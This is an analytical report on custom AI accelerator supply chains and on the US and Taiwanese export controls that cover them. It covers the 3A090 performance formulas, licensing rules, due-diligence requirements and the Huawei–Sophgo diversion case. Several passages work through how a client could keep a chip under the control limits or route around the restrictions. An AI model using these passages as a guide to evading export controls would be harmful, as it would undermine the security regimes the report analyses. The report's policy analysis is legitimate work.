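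Google has gone further and taken some of the work back. It designs the compute die, which does the arithmetic, and leaves MediaTek the input/output die, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments*. Google also buys the high-bandwidth memory itself. Under Broadcom's turnkey contract, Broadcom buys the memory and adds a markup of 15 to 20 percent, which is a lot of money on millions of chips. (CRN reported that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers. That is hard to reconcile with the earnings call, where Broadcom's finance chief blamed the memory content of its accelerators for lower gross margins.)

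This matters to a regulator because a design house knows less about a chip when its client does more of the work. MediaTek doesn't design the die that largely determines whether Google's chip exceeds a performance limit, and it doesn't buy the memory. An official can ask Google about both. A less cooperative client might not answer, and a design house in MediaTek's position could report much less than one that did more of the work.

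Changing design houses also takes time. Counterpoint Research put MediaTek's volume production about a year behind schedule, and Tan told analysts that MediaTek had started on its chip before Broadcom started on the 8i. Tan was talking about a competitor, but the delay appears in both accounts. A client that loses its design house can probably find another, but it may miss a product generation during the switch.

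### What each layer knows

Five companies in the table commission accelerators under their own names. Anthropic, Apple and ByteDance bring the number of known or reported owners to eight, and Broadcom's two unnamed customers could make it ten, unless they are already counted. Five design houses help develop the chips. The Next Web lists Intel as a fourth Google partner alongside Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell, which brings the number of design houses to six. The supply chain also includes one foundry, a handful of packagers and the same three memory makers that supply Nvidia.

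The number of projects grows faster than the number of firms. In August 2026, Marvell and Google expanded their partnership to cover several more chips without bringing in a new company. Evertiq's *Marvell and Google expand custom silicon partnership* (2026) describes these chips as "attached to" the TPU ecosystem, which may or may not include a TPU itself. With that deal and Intel's role, the five named clients and six houses have ten working relationships between them. An agency that inspects firms has six houses to visit, but if it has to approve each project, it has at least ten relationships to follow, most of which cover several generations of chip.

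Owners can tell an official what a chip is for and where it runs, but it isn't always obvious who the owner is. Broadcom expects Anthropic to become its largest accelerator customer in 2027, ahead of Google, which commissioned the chip Anthropic uses. Anthropic plans to deploy 5 gigawatts of the TPU 8i that year and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion has gone towards one gigawatt for Anthropic. Because outside investors fund this hardware, its legal owner could be an investment vehicle, depending on the contract.

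Most of the money still comes from a few large buyers. TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to make more than $886.7 billion in capital investments in 2026, with five North American companies accounting for nearly 90 percent, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). These companies publish accounts, have large legal departments and are easy to find. Export officials worry more about other buyers.

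A design house can identify clients that the public can't. BIS could ask Broadcom who its two remaining customers are, while journalists have to guess. The design house also knows about a project long before the foundry has made any wafers. In September 2026, Broadcom was already developing OpenAI's third accelerator while the second was approaching tape-out.

TSMC knows how many dies it makes and who ordered them, but it can't tell from this alone how many accelerators they become. In February 2026 Broadcom began shipping a package that combines four 2-nanometre compute dies, one input/output die and six stacks of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). A million compute dies make only 250,000 such packages. The packager knows the number of packages and how much memory goes into each. When TSMC also does the packaging, one company has both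 the die count and the package count.

Memory makers know how many stacks they sold and to whom. They invoice Broadcom for the memory in its turnkey chips, but Google for the memory in MediaTek's TPU. The memory makers' records are therefore useful for checking totals but poor evidence of who will use the chips.

### How much of the computing is custom

Companies don't consistently publish how many accelerators they sell, so every figure for the whole market is an estimate. These estimates also depend heavily on whether the analyst counts chips, servers or computing power.

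Custom accelerators are about to overtake GPUs in units shipped. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (October 2026) forecasts 25.95 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres in 2027, of which 15.26 million, or 59 percent, are custom. Its growth rates imply that custom chips make up about 46 percent in 2026. In the forecast, Nvidia remains the largest supplier in 2027 with 35.1 percent, followed by Google with 30.9 percent.

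The custom share looks much smaller when measured by servers. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (January 2026) forecast that 27.8 percent of AI servers shipped that year would use custom chips and 69.7 percent would use GPUs. This forecast is nine months older than the one from DIGITIMES and covers AI servers in general, not only high-end cloud chips. Servers also hold different numbers of accelerators, so a share of servers can't be converted directly into a share of accelerators.

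Whether Google or Nvidia ranks first also depends on whether one counts servers or chips. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts that Google's TPU servers will make up more than 40 percent of the 4.65 million AI servers shipped in 2027, passing Nvidia's. But DIGITIMES expected Nvidia to ship a million more chips than Google that year. Dividing Google's forecast chip shipments by its server shipments suggests that a TPU server holds about four chips. The two forecasts can both be right if that estimate holds and an average Nvidia server contains more.

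These forecasts have been rising. In January, Counterpoint Research expected custom chips to pass 15 million a year and overtake GPUs in 2028, and by October DIGITIMES expected both to happen in 2027. Both firms expect Google to account for about 52 percent of custom shipments in 2027, down from 64 percent in 2024, even as its shipments grow enormously. Meta is adopting custom chips later. TrendForce expects it to rely mostly on Nvidia and AMD systems in 2026 and to speed up deployment of its own chips in 2027.

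Computing power is the more relevant quantity for export control. The research group Epoch AI estimates it by comparing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second with that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU from 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Ironwood TPU as about 2.3 H100s. US export rules use a similar scale, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the operation. Epoch AI says the choice of measure rarely changes the comparison much, because chips usually perform half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long.

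Epoch AI found that, on this measure, Google owned more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. So the company with the world's largest stock already used a custom chip as its main accelerator. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips because there are far fewer of them, so its totals slightly understate the custom share.

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, so an estimate of a million chips would have a range of about 670,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed sales directly, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. Outsiders therefore know less about some custom chips than about GPUs, and a regulator with access to TSMC's or a design house's order books would improve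 most on public estimates for custom chips.

### How concentrated each layer is

Broadcom dominates the design layer. In the three months to 2 August 2026, it earned about $12.2 billion from custom accelerators, 73 percent of its $16.7 billion AI revenue. That is nearly five times the combined total of Marvell's custom silicon revenue for its latest full financial year and Alchip's entire revenue for 2025. These figures come from the companies themselves, but they cover different periods in a fast-growing market. Broadcom's revenue also includes wafers and memory that it buys and resells, so its lead in design work must be smaller than its lead in revenue.

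Counterpoint Research's estimate is less lopsided. Counterpoint expects Broadcom to have 60 percent of the market for custom accelerator design in 2027 and Marvell 8 percent, even though it expects Marvell's shipments to double between 2024 and 2027.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Broadcom and Marvell alone contribute 3,664 points. The total would be 4,688 if one firm had the remaining 32 percent, and barely above 3,664 if many tiny firms divided it. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so design is highly concentrated by that standard, but much less so than fabrication, where TSMC's 99 percent share gives a score of about 9,800.

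The study that scored advanced packaging at 8,100 appears to have used the same index. If so, the largest packager has about 89 to 90 percent of the market, the only range that can produce that score. Packaging's score falls between those of design and fabrication, but much closer to fabrication's.

Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and a regulator would need all three to cooperate. How much of their output goes into custom chips is uncertain. *Data Center AI Chips Could Change the Winners* (Castellano, 2026), an article for investors, uses a model in which doubling the number of custom chips, with more memory on each, raises total demand for this memory by about 20 percent. If nothing else changes, custom chips use at most a fifth of it now. But DIGITIMES's figures put them at nearly half of all high-end accelerators in 2026, so each would carry less than a third as much memory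 as a GPU. That seems too little for packages with six stacks, like Broadcom's. The two sources may cover different markets, or one may be wrong.

Companies in different layers also own stakes in each other. TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder, and Amazon holds a small stake in Alchip. In August 2026 Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy shares worth about $12.18 billion as part of their deal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026). Such deals could make a design house less willing to question the client paying for the chip, though Washington does not want Marvell to refuse Google.

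### Newcomers and smaller houses

MediaTek is the newcomer most likely to change the market shares. Counterpoint Research expects it to account for a quarter of custom accelerator shipments in 2028, and TrendForce relays reports that it may bid for Google's tenth-generation TPU and for Meta's chips. Both bids would depend on a faster SerDes, which MediaTek expects to have ready in the second half of 2027. Even if Broadcom fell to 45 percent and MediaTek rose to 25 percent, the two firms would contribute 2,650 points to the concentration index. MediaTek's entry has so far added a design house to the market but no new client, because its orders come from Google.

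Qualcomm entered the business by buying Alphawave, a specialist in SerDes and other high-speed links. Broadcom and Marvell count circuits of this kind among their main advantages. Similar purchases might keep the number of design houses low. When a large chip company enters the business by buying a small one, a regulator has one familiar company to question instead of two.

Socionext, a Japanese firm formed from the chip businesses of Fujitsu and Panasonic, designs custom chips for a wide range of clients. South Korea has several smaller houses, including Gaonchips, ADTechnology and SemiFive, which prepare clients' designs for Samsung's foundry. Adding Faraday in Taiwan and the six houses already counted brings the total to about a dozen firms. That is a manageable number for an agency that already keeps a list of approved designers, and far fewer than the thousands of chip design companies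 in China.

Market share, however, is a poor guide to how easily a client can get around a refusal. If Broadcom, with 60 percent of the market, turns a client away, the client needs only one other competent house to accept it, and each newcomer gives it another to ask. Design houses can therefore work as gatekeepers only if the small ones check clients as carefully as Broadcom does, even though they have fewer staff and need the business more.

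The Korean houses raise a further difficulty because their clients' chips can go to Samsung instead of TSMC. Other foundries together process only roughly 1 percent of the wafers for the ten largest clients' accelerators, but 1 percent of the 15 million custom chips that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 would be about 150,000 accelerators, enough for a very large data centre. The 1 percent figure also leaves out clients below the top ten, which would include a little-known company ordering its first accelerator. An official would have to watch two foundries for such a client.

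## When a custom chip, or help in designing one, needs an export licence

US export controls cover finished chips and much of the design work behind them, but in most cases only when the chip exceeds the performance limits that BIS sets in entry 3A090 of its control list. A Chinese company can generally commission a chip below those limits from Broadcom or Alchip without a US licence, unless the company is on a US blacklist or is buying for the military. A chip above the limits needs a licence to go to China, as do many of the files that describe it, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

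### The performance limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the present limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The limits were unchanged in August 2026, according to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. BIS's summary of the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 describes changes to the countries for which a chip needs a licence and to the checks on foundries, but no change to the limits.

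BIS uses two measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula starts with a 2. Multiplying the datasheet's operations per second by the bit length therefore gives the same result. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS uses the figure for dense arithmetic, which excludes any speed the chip gains by skipping zeros. Chip companies often include that speed in their advertising.

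| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

An exporter can send a data-centre chip in 3A090.b to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which requires telling BIS beforehand and waiting to hear whether it objects. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a aren't eligible for this exception.

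Suppose a client wants a data-centre chip that performs 290 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 290 × 8, or 2,320. On a die of 800 square millimetres, the performance density is 2.9, and the chip is outside 3A090. On a die of 600 square millimetres, the density is about 3.9, and the chip falls into 3A090.b. The dividing line is 725 square millimetres. On a die smaller than about 392 square millimetres, the density would exceed 5.92, and the chip would move up to 3A090.a.

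The three versions do the same amount of arithmetic. A client that wants to avoid the controls therefore has a reason to use more silicon than the chip needs or an older manufacturing process that packs in fewer transistors. Either choice makes the chip more expensive to build or run.

There is little room to make the uncontrolled version faster. Another 10 trillion operations per second would bring the TPP to 2,400, where the permitted density drops from 3.2 to 1.6. The chip would then need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice what a lithography machine can print as a single die. Two 800-square-millimetre dies in one package would have to stay below a TPP of 2,560, only about 7 percent more than one die allows. The client would do better to buy two separate chips, because the limits apply to each chip, not to the total. About seven of the 290-trillion-operation chips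 match the raw arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, whose TPP is roughly 15,800.

BIS calculates density using only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, the kind foundries use in advanced processes. A design house therefore can't get under the density limit by filling the package with cheap silicon from an old process. All the dies in Alchip's platform of 2-, 3- and 5-nanometre parts would count.

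Small engineering choices can also change a chip's legal status. If the designers let the 800-square-millimetre chip perform 160 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP becomes 2,560 and it is controlled, even though its 8-bit speed is the same. BIS normally takes the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, but a custom chip isn't publicly advertised, so an official would have to rely on figures from the client or the design house.

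BIS lists application-specific integrated circuits and tensor processing units among the chips that 3A090 covers, so custom chips get no special treatment, and a chip's purpose matters more. A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more, such a chip is in 3A090.a but qualifies for the notification exception. A design house could therefore develop a fairly powerful driving chip for a Chinese carmaker without a licence, while a cloud company's chip with the same TPP might need one. Custom chips aren't marketed, so their status would depend on what they were designed for. The specification usually shows this, since fast links to hundreds of neighbouring chips are of little use in a car.

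Paragraph 3A090.c separately controls high-bandwidth memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack or package. Current stacks exceed this limit several times over. The control covers memory sold by itself, but not memory already packaged with a processor if the combined part's main function is processing. A design house would need a licence or an exception to send loose stacks to a packager in China, but it could send the same stacks there inside a finished accelerator that stayed below the other limits.

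TPP doesn't measure how fast a processor can read its memory, although this often determines how fast an AI model runs. BIS has dealt with that gap through letters to individual companies rather than through the control list. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get licences for the H20, a GPU for China with nearly the same TPP and density as the 800-square-millimetre chip above. The requirement also covered other Nvidia chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't publish them. A design house that hasn't received one could build a custom chip with the H20's bandwidth, subject to the ordinary limits.

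### Chips made in Taiwan

Most custom accelerators are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. BIS can still control them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Whether the rule covers an advanced computing chip depends on how the chip was made and whether its performance puts it in 3A090. TSMC's factories contain American equipment, so the rule covers any chip from its advanced lines that exceeds the 3A090 limits.

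US export law covers any accelerator above the limits, regardless of who ordered the wafers. It applies to an Alchip chip just as it does to a Broadcom one, even if the engineers and the client are both outside the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that when BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November, it kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing chips.

Exports that fall under US law don't always need a licence. The August text still required one for sending 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world, though BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce this. Since 19 November the requirement has mainly covered countries that the United States considers security or weapons risks, including China, and five where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A Taiwanese design house can send an accelerator from Taiwan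 to an American client's data centre in Oregon without a licence.

The addition of Malaysia affects Broadcom, which keeps most of its product inventory there. A shipment to any of the five new countries doesn't need a licence if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. Broadcom should qualify, though it may have to supply information for the reports. A Taiwanese design house with a warehouse in Malaysia would qualify if the end user were American, but might need a licence or another exception for a client from another country.

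BIS has more ways to punish Broadcom than it has to punish Alchip or GUC, because Broadcom's headquarters, managers and bank accounts are in the United States. Its strongest threat against the other two is to cut off their access to American design software and TSMC's wafers, which would leave them with very little to sell.

### Layouts, advice and other technology

Besides chips, a design house may give a client drawings, simulation results, documentation for licensed circuits and advice. US export regulations mostly don't require a licence for engineering labour, but they do cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop or produce a controlled product. An engineer can export technology by emailing it, explaining it over the phone or showing a client a layout.

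Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing 3A090 chips. It has applied to China since the controls of October 2022, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. The regulations define "development" to include every stage before mass production, such as design, design data and layouts. Marvell's engineers in California need a licence to send a Chinese client the layout of a chip above the limits. They also need one to send it to Marvell's own staff in China, because a transfer between offices of the same company is still an export.

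US law doesn't normally apply to technology that Taiwanese engineers develop themselves in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule can apply to 3E001 technology for 3A090 chips as well as to the chips themselves. Nearly all advanced chip layouts are made with software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA. If that software falls under one of the control-list entries named in the rule, a layout that Alchip produces with it is a direct product of American software, and sending it to China requires a licence. The US has a weaker case for authority over general advice that a Taiwanese engineer gives without drawing on American tools or documents.

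Even for an American design house, 3E001 covers only "required" technology, which the regulations define as the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. For 3A090, that performance is arithmetic per second, in total and per square millimetre. The circuits that clients most want from Broadcom, Marvell and GUC are fast links and memory interfaces, which add nothing to total processing performance (TPP). A lawyer could therefore argue that 3E001 doesn't cover such a circuit, at least if the supplier also sells it for network chips. The argument is weaker for the layout of the arithmetic units.

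BIS also leaves out most of the process design kits that foundries give designers. A kit falls under 3E001 only if it includes libraries for chips in a different entry, 3A001. A Chinese designer can therefore usually get the kit without a licence and do the layout itself.

A turnkey contract gives the client even less technology, because the client may receive only finished chips. If the design house and the foundry are both in Taiwan, neither has to send any files to China after the client hands over its design. To stop the project, BIS would have to control the chip itself.

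Sending the design to the design house can also require a licence, because the control list covers the export of technology for 3A090 chips from China to any other country. A Chinese client that designs its own logic, makes the files with American software and sends them to GUC could therefore violate US law before GUC does any work. BIS would have trouble detecting this, since the sender and the recipient are both outside the United States. A cautious design house would still want to know the chip's expected TPP before opening the files.

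### Design software

Software controls apply mainly to the companies that sell design tools. A design house is usually their customer, but it could break the same rules by giving a client a copy. The control list has four relevant entries:

- 3D001 covers software specially designed for developing or producing 3A090 chips.
- 3D006 covers tools for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, if the tools turn logic code into a layout or optimise power or timing.
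- 3D992 includes tools for combining several dies in one package, if they plan the layout and model the dies and package together.
- 3D993 includes design tools for multipatterning, a way of printing fine features in several passes.

Broadcom and Marvell need a licence to send software covered by the first three of these entries to a Chinese client. Alchip and GUC also need one if the software is American, because it remains under US law in Taiwan. BIS sets the destinations for 3D993 separately.

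Controls on design software don't stop a design house from using its own tools to do a client's work. A Chinese company that can't buy software for a 2-nanometre design can pay a Taiwanese house that already has the software to do the design, without ever receiving the software itself. Strict controls on tools may therefore increase demand for design services. The interruption in software sales in May 2025 was too short to test this, since a large chip takes far longer to design.

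A house might also let a client's engineers use design tools on the house's computers. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS has historically held that hosting software on a US server for foreign users isn't an export, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The firm thinks the November rule narrows this position considerably without overturning it. The new restrictions apply to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power, and a few engineers drawing a layout would use far less. But if the layout were for a chip above the limits, giving it to them could still be an export of technology.

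### American engineers and listed clients

US law also restricts what American people and companies may do with goods and technology that are otherwise outside the export regulations. Section 744.6 of the regulations requires a "US person" to get a licence before supporting chip development or production at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. US citizens, permanent residents and companies organised in the United States count as US persons.

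Broadcom and Marvell are US persons, so neither could help a Chinese client prepare a chip for an advanced production line at the Chinese foundry SMIC, even if all the technology came from outside the United States. Alchip and GUC aren't US persons. Since 2023 BIS has also exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly places, including Taiwan, so this restriction doesn't apply to an American engineer at GUC. The exemption doesn't cover US companies such as Broadcom.

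The restriction concerns Chinese factories, so it wouldn't normally apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It matters most for a client that has lost access to TSMC and wants Western help moving its design to a Chinese foundry. Another part of the same section bars US persons from supporting weapons programmes and military intelligence in China, whatever the chip's performance.

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. Exporters need a licence to send them specified goods, software or technology, and BIS often presumes that it will refuse, as Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025) explains. For most listed companies, the requirement extends to items far below the 3A090 limits, so Broadcom can't avoid it by making a slower chip for one of them.

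For some Chinese chip designers, BIS has extended the licence requirement to chips made abroad. In October 2023 it listed two of them and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with a designation known as footnote 4. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* says foundries need a licence before sending chips to these companies or anyone acting on their behalf. A turnkey design house that buys wafers for such a client would be acting on its behalf, so the foundry would still need a licence even if the design house placed the order in its own name. This applies to Taiwanese design houses as well as American ones.

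Ordinary listings, those without the footnote, are easier for a Taiwanese design house to work around because they apply only to items already subject to US law. A slow chip designed for a company with an ordinary listing could fall outside the rules if it contains little or no American content, though the house would still be taking a considerable risk for one client.

A listed company can also order through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, but it suspended the change in November after trade talks with China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, a subsidiary under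 a different name isn't automatically subject to its parent's listing. A design house may legally sell it a chip below the limits, provided the subsidiary isn't passing the chip on to its parent.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has separate export controls. Companies need a permit to export products on its list of strategic high-tech commodities, and to ship such products to organisations on its entity list. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the entity list in June 2025. The permits apply to goods leaving Taiwan, so they matter to Alchip and GUC, and to Broadcom and Marvell whenever TSMC makes a chip for them.

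Taiwanese companies also need permission from the economics ministry for "technical cooperation" with mainland China, which includes transferring or licensing patents and proprietary know-how. For a chip below the limits, this requirement comes closer to regulating a design service than anything in the American rules. It more clearly covers a contract to license a circuit block than one to deliver finished chips, because a buyer of chips doesn't necessarily receive any know-how. Taiwan's National Security Act punishes people who steal trade secrets in core technologies for a foreign power. That could apply to an engineer who takes a layout to a Chinese employer, but it doesn't prohibit a design house from doing authorised work for a Chinese client.

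Taiwan can therefore stop some projects that US law permits. It also has access to people and records in Hsinchu that BIS can't easily reach.

### Case-by-case licences for China

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on some chips above the limits. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A chip below these ceilings still needs a licence if it exceeds the 3A090 limits.

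The policy covers exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applicants must certify several things, among them that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and no foundry capacity that would have served them will go to the Chinese order
- the total TPP sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what the supplier has shipped to customers in the United States, for use there, of the same product
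- the chips are not for a military user or purpose, and the recipient will check who uses them remotely
- an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States will test samples from every shipment there before it leaves

If a chip were designed only for a Chinese client, that client couldn't import any, because a supplier can ship China at most half as many chips of a given model as it has shipped to customers in the United States. To send 100,000 chips to China, the supplier would first have to ship at least 200,000 of the same model to American customers, few of whom would want an accelerator designed for another company's workload.

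Even if the client found such customers, the policy's other conditions would be hard to meet. In its summary, BIS limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule on 15 January 2026, which excludes any new design. This condition isn't among the nine certifications in the regulation itself, so a lawyer might dispute how strictly it applies. The promise about foundry capacity would also be hard to make for a 3-nanometre chip, since American clients are already competing for TSMC's wafers.

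BIS also still presumes that it will refuse a licence when the chips go to China from a third country. To avoid this presumption, Alchip would have to send them from Taiwan to the United States for testing and then on to China, and it would still have to meet every other condition.

The policy suits sellers of standard GPUs much better than design houses. Google's Ironwood TPU has plenty of American shipments, but Epoch AI estimates that it equals 2.3 H100s, which implies a TPP of around 36,000, well above the ceiling. An older and slower custom chip that an American cloud company had bought in volume might qualify in principle, but the cloud company would have to be willing to let a Chinese competitor buy the design, or at least finished chips made from it.

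For a Chinese client with its own specification, the January policy therefore changes almost nothing. A licence for a chip in 3A090.a will probably be refused. A data-centre chip in 3A090.b may still qualify for the notification exception, and a chip outside 3A090 generally needs no licence. The client and its design house so have a strong reason to decide on the TPP and die area early.

### Subsidiaries and data centres outside China

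The licence requirement for advanced chips applies to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, wherever the company is located. It therefore still applies if a Chinese company orders chips through a subsidiary in, say, Japan and puts them in a data centre there. BIS gave guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies on 31 May 2026. The January rule keeps the presumption of refusal for these subsidiaries. They are worse off than users inside China, because the case-by-case policy is only for users located in China or Macau.

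This test is broader in one way than the suspended 50 percent rule. During the suspension, a Chinese company's place on the Entity List doesn't extend to its subsidiaries, but a subsidiary still needs a licence for a chip above the limits because its parent is Chinese. American and Taiwanese houses therefore both need to know who ultimately owns a client in Tokyo or Dubai. The parent's nationality matters much less for a chip below the limits.

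Until November, a Chinese company could also rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s or, on the estimate above, 330 Ironwood TPUs. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. Operators that already exceeded it when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

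The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to investigate their customers' ownership. Broadcom sells whole racks to some of its clients, so it may need to ask a foreign buyer whom it will rent them to. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, because it doesn't consider them the same security threat.

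The restriction covers only chips above the 3A090 limits, so a Chinese company can still rent any number of accelerators like the 800-square-millimetre one described earlier, or have a design house build them for its own data centre abroad.

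## Who can vouch for a chip's performance and its buyer

Export officials can't apply a performance limit to a custom chip until someone tells them how fast it is. Nvidia publishes datasheets, but a company that commissions an accelerator for its own use has no reason to, so the foundry usually relies on its customer's figure. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that the customer's figure wasn't sufficient evidence. Its Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires foundries and packaging companies to assume that an advanced chip exceeds the limits unless a company that BIS trusts vouches for it. Only some design houses are on the trusted list.

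### Why BIS stopped taking the customer's word

Before 2025, foundries relied on a warning sign called Red Flag 19, under which they were supposed to investigate any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A customer could avoid the flag by ordering a smaller die, and the foundry's contract might forbid it to check the design file.

BIS doubted that the file would settle the question anyway. Take the uncontrolled chip from the previous section, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,320 on an 800-square-millimetre die. It could have 145,000 units that each complete a billion 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations a second. If the owner runs the clock 3.5 percent faster, the TPP passes 2,400 and the chip needs a licence for export to China. An engineer with the layout and enough time could find and count the units among billions of transistors. The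 clock speed is harder to establish, because the same silicon can run at different speeds depending on voltage and cooling. BIS counts the theoretical peak, but somebody still has to state that figure.

Huawei had already used a false order through Sophgo to get Ascend dies from TSMC. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo in October 2024, the month the scheme came to light, according to Asia Times. Sophgo and its parent, the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, both denied any business with Huawei. Nover's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China* reports that TSMC told the Commerce Department that a Huawei processor contained TSMC chips. In response, the department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers chips of 7 nanometres or below for AI accelerators and GPUs, according to Reuters' *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). A Chinese trade site wrote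 that TSMC had destroyed all the wafers involved. If the House Select Committee on China is right that Huawei obtained millions of dies, the site must have meant only the wafers TSMC still had. The committee says BIS wrote the January 2025 rule to close the gap that Sophgo and Huawei had used.

### What each company can see

No company in the supply chain can answer every question an official might ask about a custom chip. The table describes a turnkey project, in which the design house orders the wafers and sells the finished chips to the client.

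| Question | Foundry | Packager | Design house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which manufacturing process? | Yes | Has to ask the foundry | Yes |
| How many transistors? | Yes, at least roughly | Has to ask the foundry | Yes |
| How many dies and memory stacks in the package? | Only if it does the packaging | Yes | Yes |
| How fast is the arithmetic? | Hard to tell | Hard to tell | Yes, if it worked on the architecture |
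| Who commissioned the chip? | Only if the house tells it | Only if the house tells it | Yes |
| Who will use the chip? | Rarely | Rarely | The first buyer, but not always later ones |

BIS based its rule on the facts in the first three rows. They are much harder to fake than a datasheet, though none of them measures performance.

A design house could add something in the last three rows. Even a house that receives only a netlist has to know the intended clock speed, since its engineers must make every signal arrive on time. It usually writes the test programme too, so it learns how fast the finished chips run. To calculate the TPP, a house would also need the number of arithmetic units, which it already knows if it helped choose the architecture. If it received only the netlist, the client could try to hide that number by making the netlist difficult to read.

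A design house also spends a year or more in meetings with the client's engineers. A shell company is easy to set up, but a team that can discuss memory bandwidth and cooling is harder to fake. Sophgo would have had less trouble with this because it was a real chip company with its own engineers. If a company like that presents a finished design as its own, a design house may be fooled just as TSMC was.

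A design house that depends on one big customer, as Alchip did in 2024, would hesitate to ask that customer awkward questions. A turnkey contract hides the client from the foundry, but it also gives the house a good commercial reason to check the client before ordering wafers. The house orders them in its own name, months before the client pays for the chips. If officials stop the project, the house is left with accelerators that nobody else can use. A house that is paid only for engineering may have collected most of its fee by then.

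### The presumption and how to overcome it

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packager exporting such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a, the stricter of the two performance categories, and is designed for data centres. Nobody else has to presume this, so once Broadcom has a finished chip, it classifies the chip from its own figures as usual.

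The January 2025 text gave the foundry or packager three ways to overcome the presumption.

A designer that is on BIS's approved list, or that qualifies as an "authorized" designer, can vouch for a chip with a datasheet or other statement whose figures put the chip outside 3A090.a. This is the only one of the three options that deals with performance directly.

The foundry can vouch for the chip if it does the packaging itself, anywhere outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. It has to state that the logic dies in the finished package contain fewer than 30 billion transistors altogether. Packages without HBM get a higher ceiling later on, 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no higher figure for 2028.)

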